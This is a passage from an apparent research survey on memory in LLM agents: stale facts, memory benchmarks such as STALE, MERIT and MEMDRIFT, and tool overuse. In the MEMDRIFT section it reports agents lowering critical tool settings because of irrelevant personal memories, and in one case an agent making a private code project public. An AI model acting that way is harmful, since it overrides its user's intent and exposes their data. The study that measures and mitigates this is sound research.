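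For each of 74 questions with such a conflict, the model saw four statements. In one condition, these were the newest statement and three unrelated ones. In the other, the obsolete statement replaced one of the unrelated ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly without the obsolete statement. With it, Qwen2.5-7B answered 33 correctly (44.6 per cent) and Qwen3-14B answered 65 correctly (87.8 per cent). In all 50 errors, the model gave the obsolete answer.

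Retrieving more text lowered Qwen2.5's accuracy. When a keyword search returned up to 64 tokens of statements from a list of 455, the model answered 45 of 100 questions correctly. With up to 512 tokens, it answered 32 correctly, although the retrieved text always included the newest statement. The obsolete statements were already there at 64 tokens, so the extra text seems to have made an already difficult choice harder. With a list of 2,310 statements, the score fell from 69 to 58.

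The obsolete answers often match what a model learned in training, whereas the new ones are invented, so the models may have favoured familiar facts rather than old ones. Familiarity alone cannot explain the errors, because both models always gave the invented answer when the obsolete statement was absent. But the effect could be smaller for a note about somebody's commute, which the models did not learn in training. Both models are also small and come from one family, and Qwen3 ran with its reasoning mode off.

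### Settling the conflict when writing

If an obsolete fact does harm just by being in the prompt, a memory system should deal with it before anyone asks a question. CUPMEM does this by updating stored facts when it writes new ones. It divides a user's life into ten areas, such as "health and mobility" and "routine and transport". Each area has several slots, some of which normally hold a single value, such as the user's current way of commuting.

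After each chat, a language model picks out remarks about the user's current state and assigns them to slots. It compares each remark with what is already in the slot and adds, refines or replaces an entry if necessary. A simpler update-on-write memory would stop there and leave the entry about the cyclist's commute unchanged, because the cast is recorded in a different slot.

CUPMEM next predicts which other areas the change could affect. It collects old entries from those areas, plus a limited number from elsewhere, and the model decides whether each one still holds. The system archives outdated entries. If the old value is unsafe to rely on but the user hasn't supplied a new one, it marks the slot as unknown. The cast would probably make the commuting slot unknown, since the user hasn't said how they get to work now.

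When a question arrives, CUPMEM identifies the question's assumptions and blocks any that rest on an archived entry or an unknown slot. The model then answers from the active entries.

With GPT-4o-mini as the base model, this raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 per cent. The plain model even had a slightly easier task, because Chao and colleagues removed some unrelated chats to fit the history into its context window. The largest gains were on loaded questions, where plain GPT-4o-mini had scored zero.

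CUPMEM uses far more tokens than ordinary retrieval. In *TRACE*, Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran it on 60 propagated scenarios, adapted so that an agent leaves a team and returns after the change. CUPMEM used about 2.0 million tokens per scenario, compared with about 0.22 million for ordinary retrieval. Their own system, TRACE, checks old memories only when the agent returns. It used 0.5 million tokens and scored 58.9 per cent, against 80.6 per cent for CUPMEM and 33.3 per cent for ordinary retrieval. CUPMEM does most of its processing before the first question, so it should use fewer tokens per question if the user asks many.

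CUPMEM also depends on its fixed list of slots, and it may perform poorly when one change sets off a chain of others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not*, built a system that records which memories depend on which, as *PACMI* (2026) does. They tested it on 50 cases they wrote themselves and scored it by F1, which penalizes both missed and needless revisions. It beat their reimplementation of CUPMEM by 6.9 points when the effect was one step away from the original change and by 26.0 points when it was three or more steps away.

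### Why open requests remain difficult

CUPMEM answered only 32 per cent of open requests correctly for same-attribute conflicts and 43 per cent for propagated ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, without any memory system, got 71 and 55 per cent. CUPMEM's base model probably accounts for part of its weakness. When Xiong and colleagues ran CUPMEM on the much larger Qwen3.5-122B, it answered 75 per cent of open requests correctly, though they used a different judge and fewer scenarios.

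Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, suggest another reason. An answer can depend on an outdated belief without stating it. If the user has moved away from Seattle, a list of weekend ideas may still suit someone living there without mentioning where the user lives, so a checker that compares the answer's claims with memory finds nothing to correct. The models they tried as checkers detected between 44 and 100 per cent of outdated assumptions for direct and loaded questions, but between 6 and 38 per cent for open requests, where GPT-5.5 had the highest rate.

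Their system, StateAuditor, starts from the memory instead. It lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft answer fits each new value. A proposed change can trigger a rewrite only after ordinary code confirms that the quoted evidence exists and that the new remark is later than the old one. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, StateAuditor scored 73.6 per cent on all of STALE, up from 68.6 per cent for an earlier version. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls scored 69.2 per cent, so most of the gain came from how StateAuditor handled changes. StateAuditor needs about six extra model calls per question.

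### Results on other models

The low scores on loaded questions depend partly on the set-up. In Xiong and colleagues' adaptation, Gemini 3 Flash with ordinary retrieval scored 66.8 per cent on loaded questions about propagated conflicts, compared with 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the original test. The adapted test supplied retrieved extracts instead of the whole history and used a different judge, and either change could have affected the scores. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, newer than any model in the original test, scored only 16.2 per cent under the same adapted conditions.

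Other benchmarks point to similar weaknesses. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and four other models were more reliable at recognising conflicts between memories than at asking the user to clarify them. In *MEME* (2026), six memory systems averaged 3 per cent on questions about the knock-on effects of a change. An agent that kept its notes in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 closed part of the gap, at roughly 23 times the baseline cost. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

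## When memory helps, is ignored or misleads a tool-using agent: MERIT and MEMDRIFT

The STALE benchmark tests an assistant with questions. *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests whether an agent that has stored a fact also acts on it. In its benchmark, MERIT, the agent succeeds only if it calls a tool with the right value.

### A fact that only memory can supply

A typical case runs over several sessions, or episodes. A customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund, but the customer asks the agent not to issue it yet. In a later episode, they may settle on a different amount. Later, the customer asks for the agreed refund without naming the amount, and the agent has to call the refund tool with the latest agreed amount.

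MERIT also has tasks in IT operations, such as applying a fix the team diagnosed earlier, and in personal assistance, such as booking a preferred room. Easy tasks depend on one earlier fact, medium tasks on several, and hard tasks on a fact the user has since revised. About half of the tasks are independent, meaning the agent can solve them without memory.

Before any agent runs, an automated leak check confirms that the required value is not in the later request or the starting database, and that no other fact in the series has the same value. The check seems to work, since GPT-4.1-mini without memory solved none of the dependent tasks in the pilot study but 83 to 100 per cent of the independent ones. Unlike agents in StaleWorld, MERIT agents can't check a memory or re-solve the task, because no tool returns the missing value.

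Mishra and Mishra found another leak in early trials. Some agents issued the refund in the episode that was only supposed to establish the amount. The refund was still in the database when the later episode began, so a grader that looked only at the final state would have given the agent credit for doing nothing. MERIT therefore counts an episode as a success only if the required condition changes from false to true during that episode. Of the pilot's 9,940 episodes, 22 began with the condition already true, and these count as failures.

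### Why overwriting beats retrieval on revised facts

The pilot compared five kinds of memory:

- Full replay puts the transcripts of all earlier episodes in the prompt.
- Retrieval returns the past records closest in meaning to the request.
- With a summary, an LLM rewrites a single running summary after each episode.
- A fact store is an update-on-write memory, with an LLM extracting the facts.
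- The hybrid gives the agent both the fact store and the retrieved records.

The table shows the range of success rates on revised facts across the three domains, and the cost of an easy customer-support episode, including the memory's own model calls.

| Memory | Success on revised facts | Cost per episode (US cents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.046 |
| Full replay | 0.95–1.00 | 0.126 |
| Retrieval | 0.35–0.70 | 0.073 |
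| Summary | 0.70–1.00 | 0.095 |
| Fact store | 0.75–1.00 | 0.066 |
| Hybrid | 0.50–0.80 | 0.111 |

Retrieval did worst because, like LightMem, it returned the old and new values together without marking which was newer. Agents then picked the old amount, averaged the two or asked the customer. Murshed (2026), in *StaleBench*, found the same weakness with 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. Similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53 per cent of the time.

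The LLM rewrites the summary after each episode and normally keeps only the current amount, which avoids the conflict. Full replay contains both amounts, but the order of the transcripts shows which came last.

The hybrid did worse than the fact store alone in all three domains because its retrieval half brings back the old amount that the fact store had removed. As in Poikarayil and colleagues' test, an obsolete fact in the prompt can greatly hurt performance. In Murshed's experiment, the same undated statement ranked first whether or not superseded versions followed it. Adding those versions lowered the two models' accuracy by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

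Overwriting works only if the software recognises that two statements are about the same fact. Murshed tested a common method, which treats statements as versions of one fact if they are similar enough. The method returned the current value first for 86 per cent of questions when every statement gave the person's full name, but for 51 per cent when later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. *MoM* (2026) points out that a mistaken overwrite also destroys the correct value, which the agent cannot recover from memory.

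Mishra and Mishra wrote their own versions of each kind of memory instead of testing commercial products. This makes the comparison cleaner, but each kind has only one main version, and the results depend heavily on how it is built. A cruder summary that cut off old text scored between 0.00 and 0.15 on revised facts. In IT operations, replacing the fact store's hand-written extraction patterns with an LLM lowered success on medium tasks from 1.00 to 0.40, because the LLM missed facts that the patterns had caught.

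The ranking also depends on what the tasks need. In the phone tasks Wang and colleagues built, Qwen3.8-Max succeeded 56.3 per cent of the time with plain retrieval and 37.4 per cent with Mem0, a popular system that extracts facts. Mem0 had lost about a quarter of the required records during extraction. More than half of those tasks needed old records that were no longer on the phone, which favours a store that keeps everything.

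### Correct values that the agent did not use

Retrieval returned the latest value in 55 of the hard episodes, and the agent used it in 30 of them. Mishra and Mishra call the remaining share, 0.45, the ignore rate. It is the share of episodes with every required value in the prompt where the agent left at least one out of its tool calls.

With 55 episodes, the sampling error is about 13 points either way. The rate is probably also a little too high, because the software looks for the exact value and can miss a reformatted one. A person who reviewed 100 cases disagreed with the software's result on seven, and in all seven the agent had used the value.

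When an agent saw two amounts and chose the old one, it came closer to over-trusting stale memory than to ignoring memory. But conflicting values can't explain every case, because with full replay, agents also failed to use up to half of the facts they held in medium tasks, where nobody had revised anything. They tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request and leave out the others.

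A newer model also left much of its memory unused. Xu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Delivered, Not Used*, gave OpenAI's gpt-6-luna 500 programming tasks with three memory systems, one of them in two configurations. Another LLM judged what the agent did with each entry it received, and classed between 51 and 80 per cent of the relevant entries as unused. The success rate stayed within 0.4 percentage points of the 73.0 per cent achieved without memory, while costs rose by 9 to 293 per cent. Ignoring an entry did little harm here, probably because a programming agent can usually find the answer in the code, whereas the MERIT agent has nowhere else to look. In the 714 cases where gpt-6-luna acted on an entry, the entry helped in 421, did harm in 16, and made no difference or had an unclear effect in the rest.

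### Planted errors and the price of memory

To measure the harm from stale memory directly, Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to the customer-support memories. When these made up 30 per cent of records, success with the hybrid fell by 0.25, the only drop that was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.030). Success with the fact store fell by 0.20, but this was significant only before the correction (*p* = 0.013). With hand-written patterns, the fact store had lost at most 0.05, because the patterns rejected corrupted records that the LLM accepted. Contradictory and irrelevant records had small effects that could be due to chance.

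Mishra and Mishra also divide the success gained from memory by its extra cost. The fact store produced the most extra successes per extra dollar in customer support (4,839) and personal assistance (3,245), while retrieval produced the most in IT operations (6,629). Full replay produced between 1,222 and 1,741, and it would probably fall further behind over longer histories because its prompt grows with every episode.

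These figures appear to come from the easy tasks, where no fact changes. If so, they overstate retrieval's value. Its lowest score on revised facts, 0.35, came in the same domain where it looked most cost-effective. Every kind of memory pays for itself if a successful task is worth a fraction of a cent, so a single wrong refund would outweigh any difference in running costs.

### How much results vary between task sets and models

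After the pilot, Mishra and Mishra ran another 13,500 episodes with three models. GPT-4.1-mini attempted three sets of tasks, each generated from a different random seed, and the other two models attempted one set each. GPT-4.1-mini managed the memory in every case, so only the acting model changed. The table gives success on revised facts, with the standard deviation across seeds for GPT-4.1-mini.

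| Memory and domain | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, customer support | 0.70 ± 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Retrieval, IT operations | 0.38 ± 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Retrieval, personal assistance | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Summary, customer support | 0.98 ± 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Summary, IT operations | 0.80 ± 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Summary, personal assistance | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
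| Fact store, customer support | 0.93 ± 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fact store, IT operations | 0.90 ± 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fact store, personal assistance | 0.90 ± 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

With retrieval in customer support, the three seeds scored 0.45, 0.90 and 0.75, so a single run could have made the system look much worse or much better than its average. The gap between the best and worst seeds, averaged over all nine combinations of domain and difficulty, was 0.16 for retrieval, 0.11 to 0.12 for the summary and the fact store, and 0.07 for full replay.

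This is direct but thin evidence that a memory's design affects how much results vary. The gap of 0.45 accounts for most of retrieval's higher average. The other eight combinations average about 0.12, the same as the summary and the fact store. Each score also seems to rest on only about 20 dependent tasks, so gaps of 0.15 can easily arise by chance, though one of 0.45 is harder to explain that way. Finally, each seed generates new tasks and the model's output has no deliberate randomness, so the gap measures sensitivity to the choice of tasks, not run-to-run variance on a repeated task.

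Xu, Li and Xu did run the same tasks four times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.6 to 0.8 points with memory and 1.5 points without it. Four runs are too few to conclude that memory made the agent more consistent, but there is no sign that it made the agent less consistent.

The differences between models are stronger evidence. Success rates with retrieval ranged from 0.30 to 0.95, compared with 0.80 to 1.00 for the summary and 0.70 to 1.00 for the fact store. Haiku was the best of the three models with retrieval in two domains and the worst in the third. With retrieval, the model has to choose between the old and new values, and models seem to differ in how they choose. The summary's average lead over retrieval was 0.44 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.38 for GPT-4.1 and 0.28 for Haiku, all far larger than chance would explain.

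All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. Mishra and Mishra also tested two newer ones, but only on revised facts in customer support. The pattern held for Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 0.75 with retrieval, 0.90 with the hybrid, and 1.00 with the summary, the fact store and full replay.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.75 with full replay, where every other model had scored 1.00. It quoted the correct refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation instead of paying it, noting that the only evidence for the new amount was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had told it. MERIT counts this as a failure, though a company might prefer an agent that abstains in such a case.

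### True memories that do not apply

A memory can also mislead an agent without being stale. Suppose an agent has noted that its user skims novels. At work, the user asks it to merge a large product catalogue, and the merging tool offers "quick" or "comprehensive" validation. If the note leads the agent to choose "quick", checking whether the note is still true won't reveal the mistake, because the user does still skim novels.

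Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) call this tool-drift in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, MEMDRIFT, has 105 scenarios that combine five traits (impatience, frugality, minimalism, tolerance of risk and self-reliance) with seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law. The agent attempts each task with no memories about the user's habits, with five or six neutral ones, and with five or six that express the trait. The neutral memories match the trait memories in length and detail, so researchers can use them to measure how much of the effect comes from having any personal memories in the prompt.

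The degradation rate is the share of critical settings that the agent chooses worse with these memories than without them. In one run of the catalogue task, the agent lowered the validation level and made the duplicate search less thorough but kept the backup on, so the rate was two thirds. The table shows averages over all scenarios, with five trials of each.

| Model | Neutral memories | Trait memories |
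|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.05 | 0.38 |

These are worst cases, as Dabas and colleagues acknowledge. An LLM revised each scenario over four attempts to make GPT-5.2 drift as far as possible, and the benchmark uses the most effective version, so the rates don't measure how often ordinary memories would cause such errors. The newest model in the table dates from March 2026, and later models may be more resistant.

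Some of the memories also shared words with the tool's settings. To remove this overlap, Dabas and colleagues swapped memories between scenarios with the same trait. The excess over neutral memories fell from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the impatience scenarios, Gemini's degradation rate was already 0.88 when only a quarter of its memories expressed the trait.

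Three existing memory systems, including Mem0, did not prevent the problem. They often dropped the personal context when storing a remark, so a habit of eating quickly could be stored as a general preference for speed. Degradation rates with these systems were 0.35 to 0.41 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Experiments on Llama's internal activity suggest that the model treats a habit somewhat like an order. Dabas and colleagues measured how this activity changed when they explicitly told the model to favour speed or another trait. They then gave it only the personal memories, without that instruction, and pushed the activity in the opposite direction, which restored the correct setting in 49 of 66 cases.

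Real tools have similar settings. An LLM scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as vulnerable. In tests with specially written memories, GPT-5.2 drifted on 42 of 50 sampled tools that had been flagged and 3 of 50 that had not. In one case, it made a private code project public.

### Keeping irrelevant memories out

Dabas and colleagues first tried a prompt that told GPT-5.4 to judge each memory's relevance and ignore the irrelevant ones. This lowered the degradation rate from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the 0.07 with neutral memories.

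A small model, Qwen3-8B, was then used to filter out irrelevant memories before the agent saw them. It removed every trait memory in MEMDRIFT, where the line between private life and work is deliberately clear. On 50 harder cases, it kept only 61.0 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10.3 per cent of the irrelevant ones. One relevant memory recorded that the user follows the ethics of the philosopher Peter Singer, which implies that the user is vegetarian, so an agent planning meals would be less useful without it.

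A filter trained for the purpose may lose less. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MemGate, a small neural network that weakens the parts of a retrieved memory that don't fit the request. In a personal assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, memories from one area of life influenced unrelated tasks 27.0 per cent of the time without MemGate and 3.5 per cent with it. The assistant's score on a test of remembering long conversations rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8, so the filter did not seem to remove much that the assistant needed.

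## Why models call tools they do not need

The agents described so far mostly went wrong by trusting their notes or not using them. An agent can also spend time and money looking up what it already knows. In StaleWorld, the agent without memory had to solve every task from scratch, but in other experiments the model can choose to rely on what it knows. Most of these experiments compare using tools with relying on knowledge in the model's weights, not on stored notes, so their results only partly apply to external memory.

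### A definition of tool overuse

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) define tool overuse as using a tool for a question that the model could have answered correctly without one. To measure it, they first ask the model every question without tools and record the share it gets right, α. They then ask again, letting the model choose whether to use tools, and record the share of those correctly answered questions on which it now makes at least one call, β. The overuse rate is αβ. A model that can answer 80 per cent of questions alone and calls a tool on half of those has a rate of 0.4.

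On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the rate was 66 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 per cent for Mistral-7B. Qian and colleagues also gave 50 problems that needed no tools to two agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent made 44 calls, 35 of them to save unneeded results to its file system. AgentGPT made 16 calls to write code, in one case after it had already given the answer. Both took about ten times as long as the underlying model alone.

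An agent with a saved phone number faces a similar choice, since it has to judge whether an easily available source is good enough. But the number may have changed since it was saved, whereas a model that can multiply 12 by 7 today won't need a calculator for it tomorrow. The SMART definition also classifies each call in hindsight, by whether the unaided answer was right. Applied to notes, it would count every check that finds a note still valid as waste, even a quick check before a large payment.

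A note also differs from knowledge in the weights because it is text and may have a date and a source. Often the only way to find out whether a model can answer a question from its weights is for it to try.

One part of SMART, its "Time" questions, combines slow-changing facts, such as who runs Apple, with fast-changing ones, such as the company's newest chip. Qian and colleagues trained models on worked solutions that explain at each step whether to rely on knowledge or use a tool. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B made 1.05 tool calls per Time question instead of 2.05, and its accuracy on these questions rose from 56 to 67 per cent. Sorting an agent's notes by how quickly the facts in them change would also be useful, though even slow-changing facts eventually go out of date.

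The training also increased tool use in one part of the test, where the tool was asking users about their preferences. The model Mistral Nemo had asked too few questions, and its average rose from 1.80 to 3.34 per task. On a harder set of mathematics problems, Llama made less than half as many calls after training, but its overuse rate hardly changed (35.6 to 35.2 per cent). It had stopped making repeated calls on the same problem but still made one call on about as many problems as before.

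### Simple and complex problems

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. Each model first attempted every problem eight times without tools. A problem counted as simple for a model that solved it at least four times, and as complex otherwise. The models then attempted each problem eight more times with a Python interpreter that they could choose to use.

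The table shows average accuracy in per cent and the average number of calls per problem. The frontier group is GPT-5.2, Gemini 3, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-4.6 and two DeepSeek models, all of which have successors.

| Models | Simple: without tool | Simple: with tool | Simple: calls | Complex: without tool | Complex: with tool | Complex: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 93.2 | 86.4 | 0.53 | 16.4 | 46.0 | 0.58 |
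| Four models trained for tool use | 93.2 | 89.9 | 1.42 | 18.3 | 29.1 | 1.57 |
| Six other open models | 95.8 | 81.3 | 0.86 | 14.1 | 15.6 | 0.93 |

The interpreter helped on complex problems and did harm on simple ones, yet the models called it almost equally often on both.

The way Zeng and colleagues split the problems probably exaggerates both effects. A problem counts as simple because the model did well on it without tools, and some of that success was luck. On a second attempt without tools, the model would score a little lower on the simple problems and, for the same reason, a little higher on the complex ones. Combining the two groups, weighted by the number of problems in each, removes this distortion. Over the whole test, five of the six frontier models scored between 2 and 10 points lower with the interpreter.

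The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, which rose from 36 to 70 per cent. The first score is surprisingly low for such a model on school arithmetic, so something in the set-up, such as the required answer format, may have lowered it.

The calls may not explain all the harm either. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per simple problem, so it used the interpreter in at most one attempt in ten, yet its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. To cause that drop alone, the calls would have had to turn more than two fifths of those attempts from right to wrong. Perhaps the tool's description in the prompt distracted the model or changed how it presented its answers.

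Models also call tools that cannot help. When Zeng and colleagues offered only tools unrelated to the question, the best models called none of them about 80 per cent of the time, and open models did so about 62 per cent of the time.

### Estimating what a model knows

Eight attempts are enough to sort problems into two groups but too few to measure how reliably a model solves each one. Zeng and colleagues therefore had several models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools, with some randomness in the output. The share of correct answers estimates the probability that the model solves the problem unaided. The standard error of this estimate can be as large as 18 percentage points with eight attempts, but is at most 1.6 points with 1,024.

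They then sorted the problems by this share and counted how often the model called the interpreter when it was available. The model did not call it more often on problems it rarely solved alone, as it would have if it judged its own ability well. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem on those it solved alone more than 90 per cent of the time, yet often made no call on those it solved alone less than 20 per cent of the time.

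The interpreter helped Qwen3-8B most on problems it solved in 20 to 40 per cent of unaided attempts. Above about 80 per cent, using it lowered accuracy. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not show exactly when a call becomes worthwhile. It also covers only mathematics with a Python interpreter, where a model can fail because it makes a slip in its working as well as because it lacks the knowledge it needs.

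For an agent with notes, the equivalent measure would be the chance that a particular note is still true. Repeated sampling can't measure that, because an agent that reads an outdated phone number 1,024 times will probably give the same wrong number each time.

### Misjudged knowledge

Zeng and colleagues propose two causes. One, which they call a knowledge epistemic illusion, is that models underestimate what they know. To correct this, the researchers collected pairs of solutions to the same problem, one with at most one tool call and one with many. They then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

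After this training, ReTool-32B, which had already learned to use tools through reinforcement learning, made 82.8 per cent fewer tool calls, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. Qwen3-8B, which had no such earlier training, made only 22.7 per cent fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by about 1 point.

A drop in calls is weak evidence that the model had misjudged its knowledge, because training a model to prefer solutions with few calls should reduce calls either way. The difference between easy and hard problems is more informative. ReTool-32B made 80 per cent fewer calls on GSM8K, where it needed little help, and 61 and 19 per cent fewer on two sets of 30 harder competition problems, so it did not cut calls equally everywhere. But the large effect appeared in a model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the new training may have undone a habit from that stage instead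 of correcting the model's view of its own knowledge.

### Rewards for correct answers alone

The other proposed cause is that reinforcement learning often rewards a model for a correct final answer and charges nothing for the calls it made on the way. Zeng and colleagues express the choice as a condition. A call is worthwhile if

*P*(correct with tool) − *P*(correct without tool) > (λ/*R*) × extra cost of the call,

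where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If λ is zero, any improvement justifies a call, even one chance in ten thousand.

This matches what happened in training, where Qwen2.5-7B, rewarded only for correctness, went from 2.2 to 6.8 tool calls per problem on competition mathematics. Not all of the increase was waste, because the model's average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 25 to 52 per cent. To find out how many of the calls it needed, Zeng and colleagues trained it further with a penalty for each call. A wrong answer still scored −1, but a correct one now scored 1 minus 0.05 per call.

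Under this rule, a model that solves a problem 97 per cent of the time unaided should call a tool only if the call raises that figure to about 99.5 per cent. The 7B model's calls fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and its average accuracy fell by about one percentage point. A 32B model's calls fell from 2.8 to 1.1 per problem, and it became slightly more accurate.

This is better evidence than the preference training. Calls rose when they carried no penalty, and most of them turned out to be unnecessary once the models were penalized for making them. But a reward for correctness alone can explain only calls that are useless but harmless, not calls that make answers worse. On simple problems, the interpreter lowered average accuracy, so a model that judged its chances well would have avoided it even without a penalty. The harmful calls also require some misjudgement, or a habit carried over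 from harder problems.

### Prompts that also remove needed calls

A developer who can't retrain a model might tell it to use fewer tools. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using 2,250 tasks for which one tool call is enough. The tasks cover calculation, factual knowledge and multi-step procedures, such as tracing what a program will print. Most models can do the easy tasks without a tool. The hard ones are practically impossible without one, for example because they involve enormous numbers or concern invented events that no model could have learned about in training.

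The six models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, each made between 2,100 and 4,400 calls when the prompt said nothing about how often to use tools. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks alone. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly reduced calls, but on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

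The table compares that prompt with Sun and colleagues' own method, Probe&Prefill. It shows the average change per task across the six models, relative to the neutral prompt.

| Difficulty | Calls, "sparingly" prompt | Accuracy, "sparingly" prompt | Calls, Probe&Prefill | Accuracy, Probe&Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −0.55 | −6.3 points | −0.66 | −1.1 points |
| Medium | −0.47 | −7.9 points | −0.54 | −3.4 points |
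| Hard | −0.35 | −11.1 points | −0.24 | −0.8 points |

With the prompt, each call saved on a hard task reduced accuracy by almost three times as much as one saved on an easy task. Asking models to reason first about whether they needed a tool worked no better overall. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent because it wrote that it would use a tool but then never produced a valid call.

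Probe&Prefill reads the model's hidden state, the numbers the model has computed by the time it finishes reading the prompt. Sun and colleagues first had each model attempt 900 training tasks without tools, and labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict this label from the hidden state. Depending on the prediction, the software starts the model's reply with a sentence saying that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool. The model writes the rest of the reply and can still decide otherwise. The developer can adjust the probe's threshold to avoid more tool calls or to protect accuracy.

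Overall, the method cut tool calls by 38 per cent and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. It added less than a millisecond per task. The Llama models only partly followed the opening sentence, so the software had to force the format of their replies.

The probe ranked a task that needs a tool above one that doesn't between 89 and 96 per cent of the time. Sun and colleagues conclude that models already have the information about when they need a tool but fail to act on it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds a similar gap and reports that it can account for a large share of errors.

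This complicates the idea that models misjudge their knowledge. Zeng and colleagues' results show that models' behaviour doesn't follow their ability, which could happen even if a model's hidden state contained a good estimate of that ability. But "know" may be too strong a word, because a probe could rely on easily spotted cues, such as enormous numbers and unfamiliar names, without any information about the model's limits. The probe also worked within each level of difficulty, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

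A probe for stale notes would have much less information to use. The hidden state can reflect a note's age and subject, but when the recorded fact changes silently, the prompt is the same as it would be if the note were still true.

### A built-in preference for calling

*To Call or Not to Call* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies tool calls that an agent makes before it has enough information, whereas in SMART the agent looks up something it already knows. In one example, a user asks for music on Spotify without naming the song or the device, and the model calls the tool instead of asking for these details. On the benchmark When2Call, six small models called a tool in 92 to 99 per cent of the cases that required one, but correctly made no call in only 2 to 42 per cent of the others.

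To find out why, Shi and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. They identified features that are active before the model calls a tool and others that are active before it asks for details. Let *m* be the average activity of the call features minus that of the ask features. They then fitted the model's decisions with

*P*(call) = σ(β*m* + β₀),

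where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero. If only the balance between the two groups mattered, β₀ would be zero and the model would be undecided at *m* = 0. For Qwen3.5-4B, the fitted probability of a call at *m* = 0 was 0.89. All six models were undecided only when the ask features were clearly more active.

The two groups of features might work on different scales, so equal activity may not mean equal evidence. Shi and colleagues rescaled the features in several ways and retrained the autoencoders with other settings, and the preference for calling tools remained in nearly every case.

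They then steered the models by adding a fixed vector, sized to cancel β₀, to their internal activity. The table compares this with a prompt that tells the model to ask when details are missing. The number before the slash is the percentage of required calls the model made, and the number after it is the percentage of other cases in which it correctly made no call.

| Model | Unmodified | Prompt | Steering |
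|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.0 / 37.8 | 68.1 / 77.3 | 91.8 / 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 96.5 / 37.6 | 67.7 / 79.4 | 91.7 / 54.6 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91.7 / 34.7 | 61.6 / 71.6 | 86.7 / 45.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 92.0 / 41.7 | 35.9 / 87.1 | 89.9 / 45.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.2 / 5.6 | 58.2 / 59.2 | 99.2 / 5.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 98.6 / 2.3 | 94.7 / 15.9 | 89.8 / 9.4 |

The prompt made models call tools less often, but they also missed many required calls, as Sun and colleagues found too. Steering lost fewer required calls but brought a smaller improvement, and it did not help Gemma-3-4B at all. In Gemma-3-1B, even a weaker version of the steering removed 24 per cent of the calls the model had made when a tool was required. Shi and colleagues warn that overly cautious steering may suppress necessary calls, and recommend measuring both kinds of accuracy, along with task success, before deployment.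 For an agent that relies on notes, the suppressed call could be the lookup that would have shown a stored phone number was out of date.

Reasoning before answering reduced unnecessary tool calls more than steering did in Qwen3.5-4B, the only model in which Shi and colleagues tested reasoning. The model correctly avoided calling a tool in 59 per cent of cases with reasoning and 36 per cent without, and its score on required calls fell by less than a point. Results from models with reasoning switched off may therefore overstate how often current agents make unnecessary calls.

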